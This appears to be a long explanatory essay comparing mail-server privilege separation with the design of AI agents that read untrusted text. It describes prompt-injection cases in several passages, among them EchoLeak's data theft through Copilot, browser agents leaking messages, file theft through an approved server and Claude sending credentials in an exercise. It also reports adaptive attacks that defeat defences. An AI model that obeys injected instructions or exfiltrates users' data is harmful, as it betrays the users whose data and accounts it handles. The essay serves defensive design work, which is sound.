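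Bernstein's 2007 advice would have protected users better than either his low bug count or his limits on privilege. The overflow occurred near the start of qmail-local, while it read the message's header to check whether the message was looping. This check only needs to read one message and return yes or no, but qmail ran it with all of the recipient's rights. In a prison like the picture converter's, an attacker who hijacked the check could have changed only its result, which the sender can do anyway by adding a line to the header. The other steps in qmail-local that read the message would have needed the same treatment, and the code that writes to Bob's mailbox would have had to stay outside the prison and accept whatever came out of it.

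## Where does the comparison with an AI agent hold, and where does it fail?

A simple email assistant has the same basic weakness as the old sendmail, because the part that reads strangers' messages also has all the program's powers. Both fail Bernstein's total-compromise test, since a stranger who takes one over gains powers that no sender of mail should have.

But attacks on the two programs work differently, and programmers have different ways to stop them.

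| Point of comparison | Old sendmail | Simple email assistant | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input | Anyone who can send mail | Anyone who can send mail | Yes |
| Where strangers' text meets dangerous rights | One process with root | One context window, read by a model with every tool | Yes |
| What a successful attacker controls | Code that runs as root | The model's tool calls, which the harness can refuse | Partly |
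| What goes wrong | A mistake in the code | The model follows the wrong text | No |
| What a repair does | Stops the attack for good | Makes the attack less likely | Mostly no |
| What can keep the parts separate | The kernel | Nothing inside one context window | No |
| What the program has to understand | Addresses | Often the meaning of the message | No |

### An email that took files out of Copilot

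In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal a business's files by sending one email to an employee. The employee only had to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, describes what each component did.

When the employee asked a question, Copilot searched the employee's mail and files and added what it found to the model's context. It could read everything the employee could, and it put the stranger's email next to internal documents. The model had no tool for sending mail, but the email caused it to write confidential details into a web address in its answer. The program that displayed the answer, such as Outlook or Teams, could contact other machines, and it loaded the address automatically, as it would load a picture. This sent the details to the attacker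 without the employee clicking anything.

Microsoft had put three checks around the model: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved servers for pictures. The attack got past all three. Sendmail's developers had similarly kept adding checks to a program that still had its full rights.

Reddy and Gujral call this the first known prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in production, though researchers, not criminals, carried it out. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

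*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a January 2026 account by the security company Trail of Bits, describes more recent attacks on web browsers with built-in agents. In one attack, the user received a direct message on Instagram that contained instructions for the agent. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent followed those instructions, collected contact names or pieces of other conversations, and sent them out. It had access to these because it was working inside the user's logged-in account. Other attacks took data from a second website where the user was logged in. Trail of Bits compares some of these attacks to cross-site scripting, one of Bernstein's examples of what goes wrong when programs merge text from different people too early.

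### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers designers a simple test. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta drew on this warning in its requirement that, if a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

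Old sendmail had all three properties in one process. OpenSSH's child process has only the first and third, because it reads a stranger's data and answers over the network but cannot open the secret key or the password database.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which has three ways to follow it. The bot could read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. It could work without private data, for example in a test environment. Or it could read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. For most people, only the third would be a useful email assistant. The first ignores much of the mail that people want help with, and a trusted friend may still forward a stranger's text. The second has no real mailbox to work on.

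A person who checks drafts can also become careless, and Meta warns about users who confirm warnings blindly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from May 2026, reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request the more they saw.

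It can be hard to tell which properties an agent has. Copilot had no tool for sending mail, but it still had the third property because the program that displayed its answers could contact other machines. A designer who checked only Copilot's tools might have missed this.

Willison raised a different objection in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Meta's diagram marks it as safe for an agent to combine untrustworthy input with the power to change things, but such an agent can do harm without access to private data. For example, an assistant that can send mail but cannot read the user's mailbox could send thousands of fraudulent messages in the user's name. Willison regretted that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

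Willison's objection seems right. Meta could reply that its second property includes "sensitive systems", and that an account which sends mail is one. On that reading, almost anything worth changing is a sensitive system, and the second and third properties become hard to tell apart. Message smuggling against Postfix needs no private data either. Meta says that the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it.

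### Repairing a parser and training a model

Sendmail's 2003 header flaw was a bug in code with a specific job, and the attack failed on every server that installed the fix. An assistant that obeys a stranger's email also makes a mistake, but it does so by following instructions written in ordinary language, which its developers trained it to do. They can't remove this ability, because the user's own requests depend on it. Meta calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models).

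The corrected sendmail measures the comment beside an email address and drops it if it's too long. Reddy and Gujral point out that ordinary language has no fixed format to check this way. The EchoLeak email read like a normal request to a human colleague.

An attack can exploit the model's tendency to follow its user's request. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step the system required before it could carry out the user's request. A model that treated the step as required would carry out the attacker's task in order to complete the user's.

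Some mail server flaws are closer to prompt injection than the header flaw is. In OpenSMTPD's first 2020 flaw, the shell ran part of an address as a command, with no overflow involved. Programmers can prevent such attacks by choosing a format in which a stranger's text has no special meaning, as Bernstein did for qmail's internal files. No such format exists for text that a model reads, because the model has to interpret the words to be useful.

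The software around a model is easier to repair than the model itself. EchoLeak also depended on a link filter that missed one way of writing a link and on an approved server that would fetch any address. Both are ordinary defects that a patch can fix permanently.

### No kernel inside the context window

When Venema divided Postfix, he could rely on the kernel to keep its processes out of each other's memory. Inside a context window, a developer can only add markers and explain them to the model. One such defence, spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize its source and ignore any instructions in it. Nasr and colleagues found that a standard collection of known attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and against repeating the user's request. When they adapted their attack to each defence, it succeeded more than 95 per cent of the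 time against both.

The code that reads qmail's files always treats a zero byte as the end of an address, but a marker in a context window is just more input, which the model may or may not take into account. As the UT Austin course slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* put it, "A prompt-only defense asks the attacked component to police itself."

A cautious designer therefore has to assume that a stranger's text may influence everything the model writes after reading it. Trail of Bits proposes a rule for browser agents on this basis. The harness keeps a list of the websites whose content has entered the conversation. If the list has one site, the agent may send requests only to that site. If it has two or more, the agent may send none, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model's output. This is safe but so restrictive that an agent that had compared prices at two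 shops could not then order from either.

The kernel can still protect the harness from the model, and it can separate two models that each have their own context. An agent can therefore be divided only between the model and the harness, or between separate models.

An agent is safer than sendmail in one respect. An attacker who took over sendmail could bypass all its later checks, but a hijacked model can still only request tool calls, which the harness can block.

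### Acting on what a message means

A mail server receives the sender and recipient addresses in the SMTP conversation, separately from the message itself. Postfix's queue manager can therefore send on a message without interpreting the contents, whether they are an invoice or a prompt injection. This is why Postfix's daemons need to pass each other little more than a file name and a list of recipients.

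An assistant often has to work out what to do from the message alone. Suppose Bob tells it, "If the supplier says the delivery will be late, move Thursday's meeting and tell the people named in the email." Whether the meeting moves and who hears about it depend on what the supplier wrote. Bob wants the email to have this influence, so a defence that blocked it would also stop the assistant from doing what he asked.

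Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks. They found that most existing tests for agents use tasks that the user's prompt specifies completely. A defence can do well on these tests by ignoring or blocking what the agent reads, but it will then fail at jobs like Bob's. They built a test with five types of context-dependent task and ran eight defences on it. None combined trustworthiness, speed and high utility (the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes). Some defences tripled the cost, and some refused so readily that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

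A division modelled on Postfix suits some jobs much better than it suits the supplier's email. If Bob wants all mail from his bank forwarded to his accountant, the harness can use an ordinary rule, and no model has to read the messages. A model does have to read a message to summarise it, but the summary doesn't have to trigger any action.

### How often current models fall for an injection

Unlike Sendmail's header parser, which had no way to resist an exploit, a model often detects an injected instruction and ignores it. If models became good enough at this, dividing the agent might be unnecessary. This argument resembles Bernstein's view that qmail was secure because it had few bugs.

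Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal. They usually also report how often an attacker succeeds at least once in several attempts. The table shows results from tests by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Anthropic's May 2026 article, and Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1. The tests changed over time, so only the last two rows are directly comparable with each other.

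| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% after 10, 4.8% after 15 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 | Anthropic, September 2026 |

In the September test, 9.2 per cent of attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. Against most of the others, between 24 and 53 per cent succeeded. So if the model is the only defence, security depends heavily on which model it is.

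The best results come from web browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In September, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. But Fable 5.1 had help from two safeguards in the software around it, one that inspects what the model reads and another that approves or blocks its tool calls. Without them, 2.64 per cent of the attempts succeeded.

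Progress has continued since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests, so OpenAI trained a model to find new attacks.

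### What one success in a thousand adds up to

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each attempt independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5 per cent after 100 attempts and 63 per cent after 1,000. A stranger can easily send a thousand emails, so a defence with even this low failure rate would offer little protection against a patient attacker.

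Real attempts are not independent, however, and the measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.7, the formula predicts a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 5 to 6 per cent. For Opus 4.5, it predicts 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent.

One likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks always fail in 95 scenarios out of 100 and have a 2 per cent chance of success in each of the other five. The average for a single attempt is still 0.1 per cent. But after 100 attempts at each, the attacker will have succeeded in only about 4.3 per cent of the scenarios, and no number of attempts can raise this above 5 per cent. The results for Fable 5.1 do vary by type of task. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded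 in 4.1 per cent of cases where the model operated a graphical screen, 0.3 per cent of coding cases, and none of the cases where it only called tools. An email assistant that works through tools is most like the last group.

Other effects help the attacker. An attacker who studies each failure can improve the next attempt, so the chance of success may rise over time. An attacker can also reuse a text that works. If a stranger sends one injected email to a million assistants and the average success rate is 0.1 per cent, the expected number of successes is 1,000, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if the assistants all run the same model, the outcomes will probably be similar, and a given email may fail or succeed on nearly all of them. This would resemble a sendmail exploit, which worked on every server with the same flaw.

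### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is one the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences and chose an attack to suit each one. For most of these defences, their inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested them on fixed lists of old attacks or with general-purpose attack programs. In Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks, a program proposed a text, scored the result and used the score to improve the next text. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the human attackers succeeded in every scenario they were given.

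These numbers don't apply directly to the models of late 2026. The 12 defences were mostly additions to older models, some were meant to stop users from getting harmful information, and the attackers had plenty of computing power. The study is better evidence that a low success rate for known attacks in testing is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do.

Anthropic's tests of its newer models support the same conclusion. Gray Swan trained an attack program on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Without extra safeguards, the strongest version of the program succeeded in 90.93 per cent of attempts against Opus 5. On the standard test, only 0.4 per cent of single attempts against that model had succeeded. Against Fable 5.1, the program succeeded in 56.87 per cent of attempts and at least once in 38 of the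 40 scenarios. A safeguard that inspects tool results reduced the success rate to 12.8 per cent, but attacks still succeeded in 36 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real life, because real attackers usually don't know the target so well and risk detection when they keep trying.

To prevent misuse for hacking, Anthropic's software passes some of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. That is encouraging, but the requests that went to Opus 4.8 may have contained the strongest attacks, so nobody knows how Fable 5.1 would have handled them. A user of the product gets both models. The safeguard against hacking misuse had weakened the protection against these attacks, much as OpenSMTPD's developers created a route to root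 when they moved delivery into separate programs.

Better models therefore reduce the need to divide an agent, but they don't remove it. If an agent can only draft text for its user, a robust model may be enough protection. But if it can pay invoices or send out private files, even a rare successful attack can cause a large loss. Anthropic, whose models did best in the September test, says that defences in the model "will never be 100% effective" and cannot be the only protection.

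Some attacks also get past any defence that depends on recognizing a stranger's text. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step was to read the employee's cloud login credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so Claude had no reason to treat them as a stranger's, and a separate model for reading untrusted text would not have helped. Anthropic concluded that the only defence was to keep Claude from accessing the credentials file and to block the connection to the outside server.

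## What is gained by keeping credentials and code execution away from the model?

If the model and the code it runs cannot reach the agent's passwords and keys, an attacker who hijacks the model cannot steal them. This would have stopped the theft of the employee's cloud login in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, even though Claude obeyed the instructions. The attacker can still misuse any permissions the agent has.

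Keeping credentials and code execution away from the model is the part of agent design most like the separate Unix accounts in qmail and Postfix. The operating system and ordinary network software enforce the separation, so it doesn't depend on a model recognizing an attack. This matters most for agents that write and run programs, because a program can read any file and contact any server that its environment allows, whatever tools the harness offers.

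### How Anthropic split its container

Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs agents for other companies. According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's engineers first put each agent in one container, a closed-off environment with its own files and processes. The container held the harness, the session log (a record of everything that happened) and the sandbox (the restricted space where the model's code runs).

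Claude's environment held access tokens, strings that work like passwords for software. An attacker who injected an instruction therefore "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". With the tokens, the attacker could start new sessions without the first one's restrictions and give them work. Sendmail's header parser had the same problem, since it had root's rights only because the process it ran in had them.

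The engineers moved the harness and the log out of the container and put the tokens where the sandbox can't reach them. The harness now uses the sandbox like any other tool, sending it a name and an input and getting text back. The engineers could have kept the earlier design and given each token fewer rights, but they objected that this relies on a guess about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that Claude keeps getting more capable.

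Security was only one reason for the split. Before it, the whole session was lost when a container failed. Engineers also struggled to find faults, because looking inside a container often meant looking at a customer's data. After the split, Claude can request a new container if one fails, and a new harness can continue from the log.

### Where the token is during a Git push

Suppose Bob asks an agent to fix a bug in his company's private code on GitHub, a site that stores software projects. Developers usually track changes to code with a program named Git, and a "push" sends their changes to the shared copy, or repository. *Managed Agents*, a reference file for programmers who use the service, explains how the agent can push without having the token:

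1. Bob's application gives Anthropic's service a GitHub token when it creates the session. The service copies the repository into the sandbox before the agent starts.
2. Claude edits the code and asks to run the push command. The harness passes this request to the sandbox.
3. Git sends the changes out of the sandbox without the token.
4. A proxy, a program that relays network requests, adds the token outside the sandbox and passes the push on to GitHub.
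5. Git's output goes back through the harness to Claude.

The token never enters the container, so neither Claude nor any code it writes can read it.

For calls to other services, such as the workplace chat program Slack, the agent instead connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for services to offer tools to agents. Claude names the tool and supplies the text to post. A proxy receives the call and a token identifying the session, fetches Bob's Slack credential from a separate store called a vault, calls Slack and returns the result. Anthropic says that in this case even the harness never receives the credential.

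According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, each credential in the vault is permanently tied to one server address. A hijacked model therefore can't have the Slack credential sent to an attacker's server. But anyone with an Anthropic key for the same workspace can attach Bob's vault to their own session, so keeping Bob's tokens in the vault gains very little if the application leaves that key in the sandbox.

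These proxies serve the same purpose as OpenSSH's monitor, which keeps the server's secret key and gives the exposed child process only a signature. The monitor is stricter because it allows one signature at a fixed stage of the login, while the Git proxy adds the token to pushes throughout the session, whatever code they contain.

### Did the split make agents slower?

Anthropic's agents responded sooner after the split. The median time to first token, the wait between accepting a task and producing the first piece of a reply, fell by roughly 60 per cent. The 95th percentile, which only one session in twenty exceeds, fell by more than 90 per cent. Programmers have long worried that separation slows programs down, and Bernstein was willing to accept programs ten times slower.

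The old design was slow because every session had to wait for a container, even if the agent never ran any code. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) explains that Claude now starts work while the container is starting, and that sessions without tool calls skip the container. The speedup came from these changes, not from the boundary itself. Anthropic measured the wait for the first words, not the time to finish a task, and an agent that needs a sandbox may still have to wait for one. Google's *Environments in managed agents* says that a new sandbox takes up to about five seconds to start. Still, the result is good evidence that separation need not slow a program down, because a divided program can postpone or skip parts it doesn't need.

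### Separate accounts on Windows

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can run on a developer's own computer, and its Windows version comes closest to the mail servers' design. In September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or let Codex do anything they could do themselves.

In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes a first attempt that restricted where commands could write files but only weakly blocked network access. It changed settings so that common tools would try to connect through a dead address, but a program that ignored those settings could still connect. Windows Firewall could enforce a real block, but it could not apply it to Codex's commands alone while they ran under the user's account.

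Codex creates two extra Windows accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, and runs its commands under one of them. The firewall blocks all outgoing connections from CodexSandboxOffline. The harness still runs under the user's own account. As in qmail, the operating system separates the accounts.

These accounts restrict reading much less than qmail's do. Developers expect Codex to read whatever they can read, so the setup program gives the new accounts access to the user's personal folder. A hijacked command might find a password there. The firewall rule stops the offline account from sending it anywhere, but doesn't apply to the online account. Setup also requires an administrator's permission, and changing access rights on large folders can be so slow that Codex does some of it in the background.

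Microsoft has begun to build separate accounts for agents into Windows. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced that an agent would get its own standard account, without administrator rights. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview, off by default, in which each agent can ask for access to six personal folders, including Documents, Desktop and Pictures. The user can refuse, agree each time or agree permanently. The choice seems to cover all six folders together, and for many people those folders hold nearly everything private on the computer.

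### How OpenAI, Google and GitHub hide credentials

OpenAI's hosted service has much the same division as Managed Agents. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) says that OpenAI runs the harness while the developer chooses where the agent's code runs. In OpenAI's own sandboxes, a program that looks for a secret finds a placeholder. According to OpenAI, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret when a request leaves for an approved server. Separate lists control which servers the sandbox may contact and which of those may receive the secret.

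A placeholder doesn't work if the program has to calculate with the secret, for example to sign a request. OpenAI tells developers to keep such a key in their own application and offer the operation that uses it as a tool. OpenSSH's monitor handles signatures the same way. If developers run the sandbox themselves, it still needs one real key to connect to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that the agent's code can read this key, so OpenAI only lets the key be used to connect sandboxes.

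Google also adds credentials through a proxy. In *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, Schmid (2026) gives GitHub's command-line program the token "dummy" to satisfy its local check, and the proxy replaces it with the real token.

Google's two versions of the service have opposite network defaults. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* says that its version blocks outside connections until the developer lists the permitted ones. The Gemini API version allows all connections unless the developer sets a list, according to Schmid's *Gemini Managed Agents*. Several of Google's own examples set a list but end it with an asterisk, which permits every other destination. The GitHub token still goes only to GitHub, but a hijacked agent could send anyone the private code it had downloaded.

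GitHub separates deciding on a change from making it. *Under the hood* (GitHub, 2026) describes agents that work on a repository without anyone watching. The agent's container holds no secrets, not even the language model's key, which is kept in a separate proxy. The agent can read from GitHub, but any change it proposes goes into a waiting area. After the agent exits, ordinary code checks that the workflow permits this kind of change, enforces a limit such as three proposed code changes per run, and removes secrets and unwanted content such as links. A separate job with limited permissions then applies what is left.

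GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) calls this "strict privilege separation". It resembles smap's "air gap" between receiving mail and delivering it.

### Settings that ran before the user agreed

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed.

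In the simplest case, a developer downloads a stranger's project to review it. The project's Claude Code settings file defines a hook, a command that runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read the settings at startup, before it asked whether the developer trusted the project, so it ran the stranger's command with the developer's rights.

The attack didn't need to fool a model, because the stranger's text reached an ordinary parser in the harness, much as a hostile header reached sendmail's. OpenSSH's child process gives up its rights before it reads anything from the network, whereas Claude Code read the stranger's file with all of the user's rights and asked for permission only afterwards. Parsing a stranger's file is already a risk, even if the program asks before doing anything else.

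Anthropic fixed this by waiting for the user's answer before parsing or running a project's settings. This protects developers who refuse, but if a developer accepts, perhaps just to have the agent review the code, the settings still take effect. Codex's Windows sandbox addresses a related danger by stopping commands from writing to the folders that hold a project's Git data and Codex settings, so a hijacked command can't plant new settings there.

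### An approved server that accepted a stranger's uploads

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. The user's credentials stay outside it, and a proxy allows connections only to approved servers. Anthropic's own server has to be approved, because Cowork can't run without it.

An outside researcher found a way to steal files through that server. The attack began with a malicious file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list. Hiding the user's credentials did not prevent the theft, because the upload used the attacker's key instead.

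Anthropic used to think of its list of approved servers as safe places to send data. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because an agent allowed to contact a server can use every function that server offers. The EchoLeak attack exploited a similar weakness in Microsoft's Copilot, where an approved server would fetch any address. In Cowork, a new proxy inside the virtual machine passes requests to Anthropic's server only if they carry that machine's own session token.

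A proxy can also restrict what an agent does at an approved destination. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, the default rules let the agent read from GitHub but block a push before it reaches GitHub. However, a proxy needs more code to tell a read from a write than to compare an address with a list, and that code can have bugs. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up across its products, while the proxy it had written itself failed.

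### Why asking the user is a weak boundary

Claude Code originally relied on asking permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approve about 93 per cent of these requests, with less and less attention, so they are likely to miss a rare attack, whereas a kernel checks every request in the same way.

When Anthropic added a sandbox that restricts writing and blocks the network by default, permission requests fell by 84 per cent. Users may consider each request more carefully when there are fewer of them, though Anthropic doesn't report whether they did. Experienced users approve requests automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. This may be a sensible way to supervise an agent that strays from its task, but it is little help against an injected command that sends out a file in a fraction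 of a second.

The users in these figures were mostly developers, who can usually tell what a command does. Many of Cowork's users can't, so Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary.

### What a hijacked model can still do

According to the documentation of the agent software OpenClaw, hiding a secret doesn't "prevent misuse of an authorized service", and a permitted service may even send the credential back to the agent in a reply. GitHub warns that an agent without secrets can still flood a project with pointless requests. Bernstein's objection about the DNS helper applies here too, since a confined program can do harm through the job it has to do.

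His total-compromise test gives quite different answers for the designs above:

| Design | What a hijacked model can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents in one container | Read the tokens and start new sessions with them | Whatever the tokens don't cover |
| Managed Agents after the split | Push to the attached repository and use the connected services | The tokens themselves |
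| Codex on Windows, offline account | Read most of the user's files and change the project | The network, and most files outside the project for writing |
| Gemini API sandbox with default network settings | Send anything in the sandbox to any address | Credentials that the proxy adds |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Read the repository and propose a limited number of changes | Secrets and direct changes |
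| Windows agent account | Read and change files in six personal folders, if the user agreed | Most of the user's other personal files |

In Managed Agents, the split keeps an attacker from stealing a token, though the attacker may still be able to misuse it through the proxy. A stolen token can be used from anywhere until somebody cancels it. An attacker limited to the proxy can push only during the session and only to the attached repository, and the session log records the model's tool calls. That is a large improvement, but a single push could still add malicious code to Bob's product.

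Bob can prevent this by limiting the token as well as hiding it. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* advises developers to give a token only the permissions it needs, and GitHub offers tokens that can copy a repository but not push to it. GitHub rejects a push made with such a token, whatever the model requests. NVIDIA's tutorial shows that hiding a credential and limiting its use are separate protections. In it, the user pastes the GitHub token into the conversation, where the model can read it, but the proxy still blocks the push.

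An agent that has to send mail can't give up the right to send it. Hiding the mailbox login didn't protect the simple email assistant, because the model that read the stranger's message could also call the tool that sends mail.

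## How can one model read untrusted text while another takes the actions?

An assistant can have one model, the reader, handle a stranger's text and keep that text away from a second model, the actor, which calls the tools. The harness stores each of the reader's answers under a name, and the actor uses the names without seeing the answers. An instruction hidden in a message then reaches only the reader, which can't carry it out. But the stranger can still influence the reader's answers, which the actor's tools use.

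### Sending an address without reading it

Willison (2023) proposed this design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He called the model that takes the actions privileged and the one that reads untrusted text quarantined. He assumed that the quarantined model might "go rogue at any moment", so he put ordinary software between the two. This software, part of the harness, runs the tools, stores the results and shows text to the user.

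Suppose a stranger emails Alice about a venue for a party, and she tells her assistant, "Send Bob the address mentioned in this email."

1. The harness gives Alice's request to the actor, without the text of the email.
2. The actor asks the harness to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
3. The actor asks the harness to have the reader find the address in `$VAR1`.
4. The harness shows the email to the reader, stores the answer as `$VAR2`, and tells the actor only that the answer is ready.
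5. The actor calls the tool for sending mail, with Bob as the recipient and `$VAR2` as the text.
6. The harness replaces `$VAR2` with the stored answer and sends the message.

If the email also contains an order to forward Alice's last fifty messages, the reader may try to follow it, but it can only write text. The harness stores whatever text it writes as `$VAR2`, so Bob may get a wrong address or a link to a fraudulent website under Alice's name. The fifty messages are not forwarded, because the reader has no access to them and the order never reaches the actor. The actor passes the address on by name without interpreting its contents, much as Postfix's queue manager does with a message.

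This separation works only if the harness never lets the reader's text into the actor's context. Willison allowed one exception, for answers that the harness can check against a fixed list. He called his solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the actor would undo the protection. It also doesn't protect Alice from being tricked. A hijacked reader could write a summary telling her to copy a block of scrambled text into a website, and the text could contain her private data.

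### When the stranger chooses the recipient

Alice named the recipient herself, so the stranger could change only what Bob received. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a request in which an attacker can change the recipient too. The user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he wanted, and says that his email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, so the reader has to get both from there. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the reader return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the actor then sends the document to that address.

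The actor has done what the user asked, in the right order. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem by distinguishing control flow from data flow. Control flow is which actions run, in what order and under what conditions, and data flow is which values go into them. Separating the reader from the actor protects the control flow but leaves the data flow open to attack. The attack on OpenSMTPD's address check was similar because it did not take over any process.

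### How CaMeL tracks where a value came from

Debenedetti and colleagues answered with CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Willison had not known of the flaw in his own design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the system using a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of a meeting.

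The actor first writes a complete program from the user's request alone, before any tool has run. It uses a restricted form of the programming language Python. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", email, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, text="Our meeting is tomorrow.")
```

The second line calls the reader, which has to return something in the form of an email address.

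An interpreter, an ordinary program in the harness, then runs the lines one by one. It labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so `address` carries the labels of the email it came from.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that checks the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. The policy might always allow fetching mail but allow sending only to a trusted recipient. An address taken from an email is untrusted until the user approves it, so the harness asks the user before sending anything there. In the attack through the meeting notes, the reader would still return the attacker's address, but the policy would stop the document from being sent there without the user's approval.

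The division can also improve privacy. The actor needs a capable model, probably running on a company's servers, but it receives only the request. The reader's task is easier, so a smaller model on the user's computer might do it, and then the company would never see the mail.

Bernstein had criticized sendmail for doing its own tracking when it could have left that to the kernel. CaMeL's designers had to write their own, because a kernel doesn't track where a piece of text inside a program came from. Their tracking code had bugs, as sendmail's did.

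Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made it count as trusted. They also found a subtler leak. Suppose a program sets a variable named `rich` to true and changes it to false only if the user's secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter never labels `rich` as secret. The program can then send an email that depends on `rich` and reveals that the balance is high. The actor writes programs from the user's request, so a stranger could exploit this leak only if the actor happened to write such a program. The first bug seems more worrying, because ordinary programs routinely insert values into text.

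### What CaMeL costs in finished tasks

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in office work, workplace chat, banking and travel, with injections planted in the tool results. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports an early overall result in which CaMeL completed 67 per cent of the tasks. The result depends heavily on the model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) cites published figures for CaMeL with GPT-4o, which completed 53.6 per cent of the tasks with no successful attacks. In that paper's own test of GPT-4o without a defence, the model completed 83 per cent of the tasks, but 57.7 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

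*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) repeats CaMeL's results for two other models. CaMeL's utility on the travel tasks was 74.3 per cent with OpenAI's o4-mini but 1.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 963 attacks on each model, one succeeded with o4-mini and none with Gemini.

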